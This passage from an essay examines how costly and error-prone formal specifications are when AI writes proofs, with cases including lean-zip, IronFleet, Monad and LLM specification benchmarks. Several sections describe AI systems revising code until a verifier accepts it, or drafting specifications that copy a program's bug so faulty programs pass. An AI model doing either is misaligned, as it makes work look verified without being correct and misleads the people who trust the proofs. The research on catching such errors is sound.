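The six systems in the table don't fit his description, since all but the smallest have specifications at most about half as long as their code. But they are operating-system code, which has an unusually clear boundary and a stable purpose. A better illustration is one of the small VeriContest problems, which is to reverse the digits of an integer. Its specification is at least as long as the function. To define "reversed" precisely, the specification includes a second procedure that builds the reversed number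 digit by digit, with no limit on the size of the integers.

Livshits compares the specification with the program, not the proof, so even if he is right, the third premise didn't hold when proofs were twenty times longer than programs. It becomes much more plausible when AI writes both the program and the proof.

### Hours, expertise and method

Dodds's contrast between work that is difficult and work that is merely expensive helps explain why experienced people disagree about the premise. A task may be hard because it takes a long time, because few people know how to do it, or because nobody has a reliable way to do it.

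Proofs written by hand took far longer than specifications, but for a growing range of software, people now spend more time on the specification than on the proof.

The expertise needed has changed too. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's, which he thought required PhD-level training. AI agents now supply much of that skill. Category Labs advises engineers to learn just enough Lean or Rocq (an older proof assistant) to judge whether a formal statement is correct. Judging it also takes knowledge of the system it describes, which an outside proof expert may not have.

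Making proofs easier to produce doesn't give people a method for writing specifications. Proving has a method of sorts, because the checker rejects a bad proof, usually with an error that shows where it failed, and an agent can keep trying. VeriContest's agents could submit up to 40 attempts at each theorem, and most needed one. People have no equivalent test for whether they have specified the wrong thing.

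Category Labs wanted its system to be user-friendly but had no formal definition of that. An internal review then found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. More hours of proving would not have produced the missing requirement, which the company could write down only in hindsight: the system should cancel a transaction only if letting it through could leave a later one unable to pay its fee.

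Dodds mostly complains about the lack of a method for writing specifications, so he could have been right even in 2009, when seL4's proof took 33 times as long as its specification. Kleppmann rejects the premise that specifying takes more work than proving when proofs are written by hand, but he still thinks specifications need expertise and careful thought, so the two mostly agree about the work that remains. Without a method, the effort of specifying, s, becomes hard to estimate, which can be worse for someone planning a project than a large but predictable effort.

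### Design errors found along the way

Some of the hours spent on a specification would otherwise go to fixing mistakes later. The Monad blockchain is an example. Its computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they accept each transaction based on an account balance that is a few blocks out of date. To make sure the sender can still pay the fee, the system reserves 10 MON, the blockchain's currency, in each account. Category Labs specified that the sender of any accepted transaction must be able to pay its fee when it runs. If a sender couldn't, the whole chain would halt.

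The first design checked only the sender's balance. But a transaction from Bob could trigger code that emptied Alice's account, leaving her unable to pay for her own transaction if it came next. Category Labs found the error within a few weeks of starting to model the design and prove the property, before anyone had written the code. A later design, which let users choose the size of their reserve, had a different error, which the company also caught before implementation. In June 2026, the company asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review the original design document, and the model missed the first error.

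Specifying and proving happened together in these two cases, so their effects are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in the case of a third bug, which got into the code and crashed a computer on Monad's test network. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find this bug by reading the code and the design document. After Category Labs gave the model a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample, it found the bug without proving anything. The company now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, fixes the design, and only then tries a proof. This evidence comes from a handful of trials on one company's system, and it doesn't show how many hours were saved.

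In the seL4 project, designing the kernel through a Haskell prototype and then writing it in C took 2.2 person-years. A standard estimating tool gave four person-years for an ordinary kernel of that size. The team concluded that the prototype had saved effort. By this rough comparison, it saved nearly two person-years, several times the effort spent on the abstract specification. However, a runnable prototype helps programmers in ways that a specification alone does not.

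How much of s a team recovers this way depends on how expensive the errors are and how early someone finds them. On a blockchain, where nobody can reverse a payment, one serious bug may cost more than the whole specification. For a small feature in an internal tool, the bugs may never cost as much as an afternoon spent specifying it. That comparison kept most developers away from formal verification in the first place. Timing mattered even at Category Labs, where the proof work also led to a simpler reserve system, with definitions and proofs less than half as long. The company has not adopted it, partly because the idea came after the audits for Monad's launch.

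## Errors in specifications and how they are detected

According to the third premise, specifications are also more error-prone than proofs. People and AI systems make many mistakes in proofs, but a proof checker catches almost all of them. No tool can do the same for a specification because, as Lahiri points out, only the user knows what it should require. Someone who makes very few mistakes in a specification may therefore still leave more in it than an AI system leaves in a long proof.

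An error in a specification does no damage on its own. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out that a verified component can violate its verified properties only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it. This is reassuring when a competent programmer wrote the code with the right behaviour in mind, but less so when an AI system keeps revising a program until the checker accepts it, because a program that exploits the flaw passes as easily as a correct one.

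### Five kinds of error

The specification of a function usually has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which restricts the outputs. A proof of the function covers only inputs that meet the precondition. Either condition can be wrong, and so can the assumptions about everything around the function.

| Error | Example | What still passes the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | A function that counts the rungs to add to a ladder must return a number no smaller than 0 | A program that always returns 0 |
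| Too strong | A function that swaps upper and lower case may receive only characters between "A" and "z" | A program that mishandles "+" |
| Contradictory | The input must be above 10 and below 5 | Any program |
| Wrong about the environment | One read from the network always returns a whole request | A server that crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Silent about a part | The theorems about a ZIP library leave out the code that reads file headers | A header reader that crashes on a malicious file |

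A specification is incomplete if it is too weak and accepts some incorrect behaviour, and unsound if it is too strong and rejects some correct behaviour.

Some of these errors appear during the proof. If a postcondition is too strict or contradictory, a correct program can't satisfy it and the proof fails. De Moura counts this as a benefit of proof, since wrong assumptions show up as steps that nobody can prove. An overly strict precondition instead makes the proof easier, because the program has fewer inputs to handle, and a contradictory precondition makes the proof trivial.

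*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found an extreme case in Houdini, an older tool that drafts specifications for Java programs from templates. Houdini starts with many candidate clauses and deletes those the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini's specifications passed the verifier for 94% of the 120 programs in one benchmark, more than those of any other method tested. But across the study's two benchmarks, 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition also had a precondition that excluded every valid input. Verifying another function that calls the program would expose this error, because it requires proving that the precondition holds, but the error can go undetected if only unverified code calls the program.

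The specification in the case-swapping example, also from Misu and colleagues, has two errors. Its precondition is too strong because it excludes "+", which the program correctly returns unchanged. Its postcondition is too weak because it requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every "a" into "Q" would satisfy it.

### Common elements

A specification can look right to experts and still be too weak. One of Lahiri's examples is a request to find the elements that two lists, a and b, have in common. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It had two clauses:

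- for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b; and
- no element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification strong. But the empty list satisfies it for any a and b, because the clauses restrict what may be in the result and never require anything to be there. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first clause fixes this, because x must then be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

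Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so that the right answer is 2, 3. Here is what happens to five wrong answers:

| Wrong output | Original specification | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects: 2 and 3 are missing |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects: 3 is missing |
| [3] | Accepts | Rejects: 2 is missing |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects: 2 appears twice | Rejects: 2 appears twice |
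| [1, 2, 3] | Rejects: 1 is not in both lists | Rejects: 1 is not in both lists |

The original specification rejects two of the five, and the corrected version rejects all five. The clause about repeats is necessary because the "if and only if" condition alone would accept 2, 2, 3.

This is how Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures the quality of a specification. He starts from a set of tests, each an input with its correct output. The specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every correct output. He then alters the outputs to make them wrong and calculates

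completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

To check a single output, the tool replaces the body of the function with a line that returns that output, and the verifier then tries to prove that the specification holds. This works even before anyone has written the real function. In the example, the original specification scores 0.4 and the corrected one scores 1.

But the score depends on which wrong answers the tool tries. The original specification would have scored 1 if the tool had tried only [2, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3], and 0 if it had tried only the other three. It scored 0.6 on Lahiri's own test lists. His tool alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random number. The original specification catches every insertion and misses every drop, so its score is the share of alterations that were insertions. Lahiri argues that the alterations should resemble mistakes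 that people and AI systems make, which is hard to do in a general tool.

Lahiri applied the method to 64 specifications and, even with crude alterations, found at least three incomplete ones that the reviewers had labelled strong. One was for a function that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. The specification required only that no difference exceed the result, so a billion would satisfy it for most lists. In a few other cases, a correct specification failed the soundness check because the test was wrong. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25. A failed check shows that a test and a specification disagree, and a person has to work out which one to fix.

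### Altering the program

Another approach is to alter the program and leave the specification alone. If the altered program still passes the verifier, either the change made no difference to its behaviour or the specification is too weak to rule out the new behaviour. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) presents a tool that makes 40 kinds of alteration and runs it on 794 real-world Dafny programs. A manual review of some of the alterations that passed found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code.

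Misu and colleagues use the case-swapping function to show the problems with scoring a specification against altered programs. An existing benchmark alters the function in 33 ways and measures the share of altered versions that fail verification. The faulty specification scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09, and an exact postcondition 0.94. No specification can score 1, because two of the altered programs behave exactly like the original. Removing the precondition that wrongly excludes "+" raises the score only to 0.39, and that gain comes from a proof the verifier couldn't finish. Misu and colleagues therefore report soundness and completeness separately for the precondition and the postcondition, so that whoever revises the specification knows which part to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it.

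*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input. To show that a specification is weak, the tool produces a second program that also passes the verifier, together with an input for which the two programs return different outputs. One example is the ladder function. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0, although both meet the specification.

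To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice on the same input, then uses the verifier to try to prove that the two results are equal. The verifier may use only the specification, not the function's code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows just one result for each input.

Of 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak. That share is misleadingly high because most of them came from a benchmark whose makers had asked an AI system for both a weak and a strong version of each specification. The human labels in the other benchmark are more informative. People had judged 185 of its specifications strong, but 19 of these, about one in ten, were weak.

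A specification that is weak in this sense isn't always wrong. The corrected specification for common elements accepts 2 and 3 in either order, which is fine if the user doesn't care about the order. So some of the 19 may allow only harmless variation. A specification can also be strong but wrong. Silva and colleagues found one that allowed exactly one output for every input, but it was not the output that the task described. No amount of altering would expose that error, because the specification precisely describes the wrong behaviour. A test with the right expected output could expose it, but someone would have to know that output.

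### The lean-zip case

Lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, is a small example of how a correct proof can leave out cases because its precondition is too strong. Its main theorem, that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, holds at every compression level but only for data under about a gigabyte. Nobody wanted this limit, but according to de Moura, the AI agent had to bound the number of steps to complete the proof and chose a bound that was large enough. He thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

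The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. It doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can read files made by other programs, or that other programs can read its files. The evidence for that compatibility is that the Lean version passed the original library's test suite. Senjak (2018) had gone further in a doctoral thesis by formalizing in Coq (now called Rocq) the published standard for Deflate, the compression format zlib uses. Like lean-zip's developers, he also proved that his compressor and decompressor were inverses.

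In April 2026, a blogger tried to break lean-zip. His post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how he removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not know about the proofs and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find one that makes it fail. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

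The agent found no memory-safety errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking this against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to crash a service that opens archives. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

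The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. When n was close to the largest number a 64-bit computer can represent, the sum wrapped around to a tiny number. The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes but could read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

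Only the archive bug is a specification failure. No theorem covered the archive reader, so the checker had nothing to reject. The runtime bug, an overflow, is a failure of the trusted base, the software that every proof relies on. Even a perfect specification of every line of lean-zip would not have removed the overflow.

The two bugs also differ in how much work it takes to prevent their recurrence. Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in a release on April 14 and added checks so that similar overflows crash the program instead of corrupting memory. Every Lean program benefits from the fix once its developers rebuild it. To prevent a recurrence of the archive reader's bug, someone has to notice that part of lean-zip has no specification and write one, and the next library will have other unspecified parts.

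### Bugs in verified systems before AI

Lean-zip fits a pattern that researchers had seen in software verified without AI. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on its contents. The systems were called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system;
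- 3 in the verification tools; and
- 2 in the specifications.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the computers use to stay in agreement, which are notoriously difficult and were what the developers had mainly verified. Over one year, users of four unverified systems reported 12 bugs in the corresponding parts. The comparison is rough, because those systems are much larger and have many more users.

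One specification bug was in IronFleet. When a computer doesn't receive a reply, it sends its request again, so a server has to recognise duplicates. Otherwise a request to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's code handled duplicates correctly, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate handling by changing seven lines, and the modified version still passed the verifier.

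IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about this and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include handling each request only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The two groups of experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what users were entitled to expect, which shows how hard it can be even to count errors in specifications.

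The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was visible. Instead, after confirming that the post was visible, it checked the post's visibility again, so the second check could never fail.

Two of the 16 bugs were errors in specifications, but most of the others also involved a gap between what the proofs assumed and how the system behaved. All 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from such mismatches. Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, and crashed when it didn't. Chapar assumed that the network never lost or duplicated messages, but sent them by a method that doesn't guarantee this. Counting these 11 with the two specification errors, 13 of the 16 bugs involved something that a specification left out or a false assumption.

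The tool bugs were simpler. Whenever the prover crashed, one script reported that every program had passed, even a program that asserted something false. As with the Lean runtime, people can fix such a tool once for everyone who uses it.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but later work found similar errors. According to Silva and colleagues, the IronSpec project found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

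So the third premise is largely right about errors, though for a narrower reason than the one stated. These studies show that mistakes in specifications survive verification and that most of the damage comes from parts of a system that nobody specified, but they don't show that people make more mistakes in specifications than in proofs. They also cover only specifications that somebody has examined closely, and ones that an AI system has just drafted may be worse.

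### Which checks people must repeat

The four main ways to find these errors are testing the specification, searching for counterexamples, writing a second specification, and proving properties of the specification itself. In the formula for total cost, the tools for all four belong in F. Most of the remaining work belongs in v because it recurs with each new specification.

**Tests** that Dafny checks against the specification at compile time are effective at revealing incomplete postconditions, according to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026). Every function's tests need correct outputs. Misu and colleagues found that five well-chosen tests per program gave nearly the same results as twelve, but they obtained the correct outputs by running a reference program that already worked. The old program can supply them in a rewrite, but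 a person has to supply them for a new function.

Passing such tests is also fairly weak evidence that a specification is correct. When two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications, the test-based verdict on the postcondition matched their overall judgement in only 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs.

**Counterexamples** take much less of people's time because a computer finds them. Silva and colleagues' tool averaged less than a minute of computing per function and settled 91% of cases by itself. A person still has to decide whether each counterexample matters, but this is easier than reading logic. For example, most people could judge whether the function should be allowed to return 0 for a ladder whose only rung is 463 units off the ground.

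These were small, self-contained functions, and Silva and colleagues expect industrial code to be harder. Fonseca and colleagues' search on IronFleet gives some idea of how much harder. Their tool disabled pieces of code at random until it found a version that ignored duplicates and still passed. It needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third, and a developer first had to choose which functions to try.

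Checking a specification against a second one takes the most work of the methods described here, since someone has to write the second one for each artifact. De Moura suggests an approach that takes less work, in which a person and an AI system write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI system then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent. People can run the slow program and see what it does, which they can't do with most logical formulas. But the two versions can still share a mistake, especially if the same AI system wrote both.

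**Proofs about the specification** are the easiest to share. Whether a specification allows only one output is the same question for every function, so Silva and colleagues' tool can write the test program automatically. For strong specifications, the automatic proof took a median of 2.6 seconds. Other questions apply to all systems of one type. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could leave the counter at any value. No system that keeps copies of data in agreement should allow this, so the same test could serve many projects. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that such tests be written by people who did not write the specification.

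They also suggest verifying a whole application on top of a verified library. The application's proof can use only what the library's specification guarantees, so if that specification is too weak, the proof will fail and lead someone to the gap. For example, a counter that must count each request once could not be proved correct on top of IronFleet unless the counter itself removed duplicates. In a large system, this checks many of the internal specifications without extra human work. But no further program is verified on top of the application, so a person has to check the application's own specification against what the users want.

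## Specifications drafted by AI and approved by people

A request to remove duplicates from a list can mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every repeated number. By Lahiri's account, a language model typically responds with a short Python program that keeps the first copy of each. A specification for the other reading needs two clauses:

- every number in the result appears exactly once in the input; and
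- every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result.

A more capable model might guess better from the surrounding code which reading the user wants, or realise that it should ask, but only the user can confirm which one is right. In that sense the fourth premise, that AI does not remove the human part of the work, is true even of this tiny function. But here the human part is only answering one question about a list of five numbers. The premise matters for the cost of verification only if people have to do much more than that for each artifact, either because AI drafts are often wrong or because they take a long time to check.

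### How well AI drafts specifications

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested six models on the 164 small Python tasks of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. For each task, the models received a plain-language description and a correct program, and had to write a specification in Rocq. One task is to sort the numbers at every third position of a list, starting with the first, and leave the rest in place, so that 9, 1, 2, 4 becomes 4, 1, 2, 9. The team's own specification has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the numbers at the other positions don't move, and the numbers at every third position are in order.

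The team substituted real inputs and outputs into each draft, using an average of 756 correct pairs and ten incorrect ones per task. A draft passed if an AI prover could prove that it accepted every correct pair and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The newest models tested dated from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote passing drafts for 28% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for about 15%, and the three older models for less than 5%.

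These low scores depend heavily on the prover. Even with specifications written by experts and reviewed by other experts, the same prover could confirm all the correct pairs for only 30% of the tasks. Gemini's drafts therefore did almost as well as the experts' specifications. Yang and colleagues found that the models' main problem was writing valid Rocq, not misunderstanding the task. About a fifth of Gemini's drafts and 92% of DeepSeek-V3.1's did not compile.

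Coding agents can fix this kind of error by running the compiler and trying again. In *VeriBench* (2026), Miranda, Daruru and colleagues gave AI systems Python files, each with a description, a working program and tests, and asked for a Lean version with theorems and proofs. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) produced only valid Lean files. Given one attempt and no compiler, Sonnet 4.6 produced valid Lean 31% of the time.

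The agents' theorems rarely matched the ones human curators had written for the same programs. An AI judge rated each match from 0 to 10, and both agents averaged about 1. These ratings are hard to interpret because the judge was Sonnet 4.6, the same model that ran Claude Code, and nobody had calibrated it against human ratings. The agents also had to guess which properties the curators would consider important, so a low rating may mean only that an agent proved a different property.

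Models do better on a benchmark that describes the wanted behaviour. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets 161 problems in which a model reads a description, writes a specification that must match a hidden reference, and then writes a program that provably meets it. Early models fully solved one problem. According to Miranda and colleagues, Sosso and colleagues (2026) have since reported that Claude Code solves nearly all of them when it can use the compiler, and have found bugs in the benchmark's specifications. Progress has been fast, since OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote a sound and complete specification for only 52% of the tasks in *VERINA*, a similar benchmark.

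Current agents can usually draft the specification for a small function with a clear description. They do much worse when they also have to decide which properties are worth proving, although the gap may be smaller than it appears on VeriBench.

### Copying the program's mistakes

Yang and colleagues gave their models only correct programs. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the program may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 were correct and 903 were wrong. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write a specification for each program, and an automatic verifier, Frama-C, then tried to prove that the program met it. The team switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what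 the models can do.

One contest problem asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n. Order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it specified that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved this immediately. When it also saw the problem statement, it wrote a definition instead:

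r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2

Frama-C could not finish this proof, which needs induction. The definition is still the more useful specification, because a person can compare it with the problem statement, while the version that passed only repeats the program. If the programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same mistake and still passed.

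The same thing happened across the 500 correct programs. Specifications passed 23% of the time when the models wrote them from the code alone, 18% when the models also had the requirement, and 9% when they had the requirement but only the function's name and input types. A stronger prover would probably close much of this gap, so the gap isn't a reason to draft specifications from code.

For the 903 wrong programs, the models received both the requirement and the code, and nobody told them that the code was wrong. A specification that follows the requirement should make verification fail here. Wang and colleagues ran tests to classify each specification:

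| Result for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid specification | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Verification failed, and the specification matched the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Verification failed, but the specification was also wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Verification failed, and the tests could not classify the specification | 82 | 303 | 116 |
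| Wrong program passed because the specification followed the bug | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Wrong program passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

Each model wrote a specification that demonstrably matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5's true figure may be higher, because a third of its specifications were too complex for the tests to classify.

The last two rows are the dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 let 33 wrong programs through, usually because it had written the specification to match the bug. Under the same conditions, 126 correct programs passed, so about one in five of the programs with a completed proof was wrong.

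The proportion of verified programs that are wrong depends on the mix of programs, and this benchmark has nearly two wrong programs for every correct one. If 90% of the programs had been correct, the same pass rates would have left about 1.6% of the verified programs wrong. That is much lower, but people who ask for a proof usually expect it to rule out such errors.

Wang and colleagues also had the models draft conditions from the requirement alone, then revise them using the code and the verifier's error messages. Across the three models, this raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. The verifier's feedback is ambiguous in this setting because a failed proof may mean that the specification needs fixing or that the program has a bug.

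The models were often better at interpreting the requirement than their specifications suggest. On 557 of the programs, the team compared the formal approach with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in plain language what the program has done at each step and then judges whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 6.4% of the faulty ones. The best formal approach recognised only 33% of the correct ones. A model could therefore usefully check a program against its requirement before anyone attempts a proof, although its verdict carries no guarantee.

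Whether a specification should come from existing code depends on the job. A faster copy of an old program should behave the same way, so its specification can come from the old code. For a bug fix or a new feature, the existing code is in doubt, so the specification has to come from somewhere else. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen that takes it from published internet standards. AI agents translate a standard's prose into a formal language for data formats, using generated tests to refine the translation, and a verified tool turns the result into a parser. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats. In these cases, the people who wrote the standards had already made most of the decisions.

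### Lean Squad

In *Lean Squad* (2026), Don Syme, a principal researcher at GitHub Next, tries to take people out of the process almost completely. AI agents study an existing codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems in Lean. On three codebases, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is the most direct challenge to the fourth premise, because the human work per theorem was close to zero.

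The theorems' value depends on their content, and their number is a poor guide to it. In a hypothetical example, a function limits a drone's throttle to between 0 and 100. An agent could prove that the result never exceeds 100, that it never falls below 0, and that applying the function twice gives the same result as applying it once. A function that always returns 0 also satisfies all three theorems, but it would keep the drone on the ground. The missing theorem is that the function leaves any throttle setting already within the limits unchanged.

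The agents must also have made most of the judgements about which properties were relevant, because even one minute of a person's time on each of 1,200 theorems would have added up to 20 hours, too much to count as near-zero labour.

The autopilot bugs are better evidence than the theorem count, because a developer can confirm a bug by looking at what the program does, without having to decide whether a specification expresses the intended property. Unreviewed specifications are therefore well suited to finding bugs, where a bad specification usually causes a false alarm or misses a bug that nobody would have found anyway. They are much less suitable as a guarantee, because a bad specification can then lead people to trust a faulty program.

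In earlier results reported by Lahiri, AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of bugs from large Java projects. Daikon, an older tool that infers specifications from program runs, had missed some of the bugs they caught.

### Asking users about examples

Most users can't read formal logic, but they can usually say whether an answer is the one they wanted. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, relies on this:

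1. A model reads the request and writes several candidate programs and tests.
2. The tool looks for an input on which the candidates give different outputs.
3. It shows the user that input with one possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and then looks for another disagreement.

Suppose that the model writes three programs for the "remove duplicates" request:

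| Candidate program | Output for 1, 2, 3 | Output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Keep the last copy | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Drop every repeated number | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 4 |

All three programs return the same output for the input 1, 2, 3, so asking the user about it would not help choose between them. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, each program returns a different output. If the user accepts the output 1, 3, 4, one question is enough. If not, a second question decides between the other two programs.

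A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining interpretations, so k well-chosen questions could in principle distinguish up to 2^k of them. Ten questions could separate about a thousand. The number of questions can therefore grow much more slowly than the number of interpretations.

But the tool can only ask about differences among its candidate programs. If every candidate keeps the first copy of a repeated number, the tool won't ask about it, and a user who wanted every copy removed gets no warning. Lahiri adds that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for long programs and tasks involving several functions.

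In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding, and most preferred using the tool. The sample was small, the problems came from benchmarks, and the 2024 study used much weaker models than today's. Weaker models may have increased the tool's measured benefit, since they make more mistakes for users to notice.

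An approved example tests only one case, so a specification can agree with every answer the user gave and still be wrong for another input. But the same procedure could work on candidate specifications, by looking for an output that one accepts and another rejects. By judging that output, the user would choose between the specifications without reading either one.

Reviewers can also save time by checking fewer statements. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For instance, if a module maintains a sorted list, a reviewer can approve a single rule that the list is always in order, instead of looking for that rule in the specification of every function that changes the list. The reviewer must still check what each function is supposed to add or remove.

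### Auditing what the proof relies on

When AI writes millions of lines of proof, people have little reason to read them, because the proof checker has already verified them. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the plans of a research programme at ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research. The May 2026 version argues that as proof scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit these carefully.

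ARIA is funding tools for this work, some of which would let people and AI systems write specifications together, moving back and forth between informal ideas, diagrams and formal statements. Others would help people express requirements that they know only partly, or that several people know between them. For auditing, the tools would point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ARIA wants a small team to be able to steer and check a much larger group of agents. These are still goals, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

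Ammann also raises a problem that better explanations can't solve. A specification for a power grid has to include an acceptable risk of failure, and the people a failure would affect may disagree about how much risk to accept. ARIA wants to develop ways for these people to deliberate, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences. The dispute over IronFleet's duplicate requests was a small example of such a disagreement.

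June Andronick and Gerwin Klein run the verification company Proofcraft and co-wrote the 2017 review that discusses seL4's proof effort. They worry about people skipping the audit. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that developers who automate specifications with AI may get a false sense of security. The GPT-5.5 results show how this could happen. A developer who saw only that Frama-C had accepted a program could not tell whether the specification came from the requirement or from the bug.

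People can also become overconfident without AI. The same report quotes Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis. His company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found more faults in the verified code.

More optimistic writers expect AI to help with the audit as well as the drafting. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an essay written when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new, argues that people shouldn't have to write, or even understand, large formal specifications. It estimates the human effort for different kinds of software:

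- **Properties that everyone wants**, such as not crashing, need almost none.
- **Rebuilding an existing system** may need a small amount of informal guidance.
- **New functions** need people to explore the options and choose between them, with help from AI.

For new functions, the essay describes a scenario in which users question several AI models, try out simulated behaviour, and ask for summaries, criticism and alternatives. The scenario includes formal deliberation by people when mistakes would be serious, as in aircraft control.

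The essay's estimates fit the evidence on where specifications come from, but they aren't measurements. Summaries also carry a risk of their own, because they can hide errors in the specification. For example, GPT-4's faulty specification for common elements accepts an empty list, but a model could easily summarise it as "the result contains the elements that both lists share, without repeats". The user would approve the faulty specification because the summary describes what they wanted.

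A concrete question avoids this problem. If a tool asks whether an empty result is acceptable for the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), the user will say no, and the verifier can check that answer against the formal specification. AI explanations are therefore safest when they lead to examples that both the user and the verifier can check.

### How little time review could take

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified key security properties of the Signal protocol, which protects messages in Signal, WhatsApp and other apps. The proof covers the compiled code that runs on devices. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and AI models drafted the specifications together and that human experts reviewed every one. The whole project took four weeks.

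According to the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check. If this means 1% of the Lean code, people had about 65,000 lines to check, 13 times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

DeepMind's team also tested whether its specifications could catch known bugs by putting two old ones back into a copy of Signal's code. The system proved that both faulty versions were insecure. This is good evidence that, at least for those two bugs, the specifications did more than describe whatever the code did.

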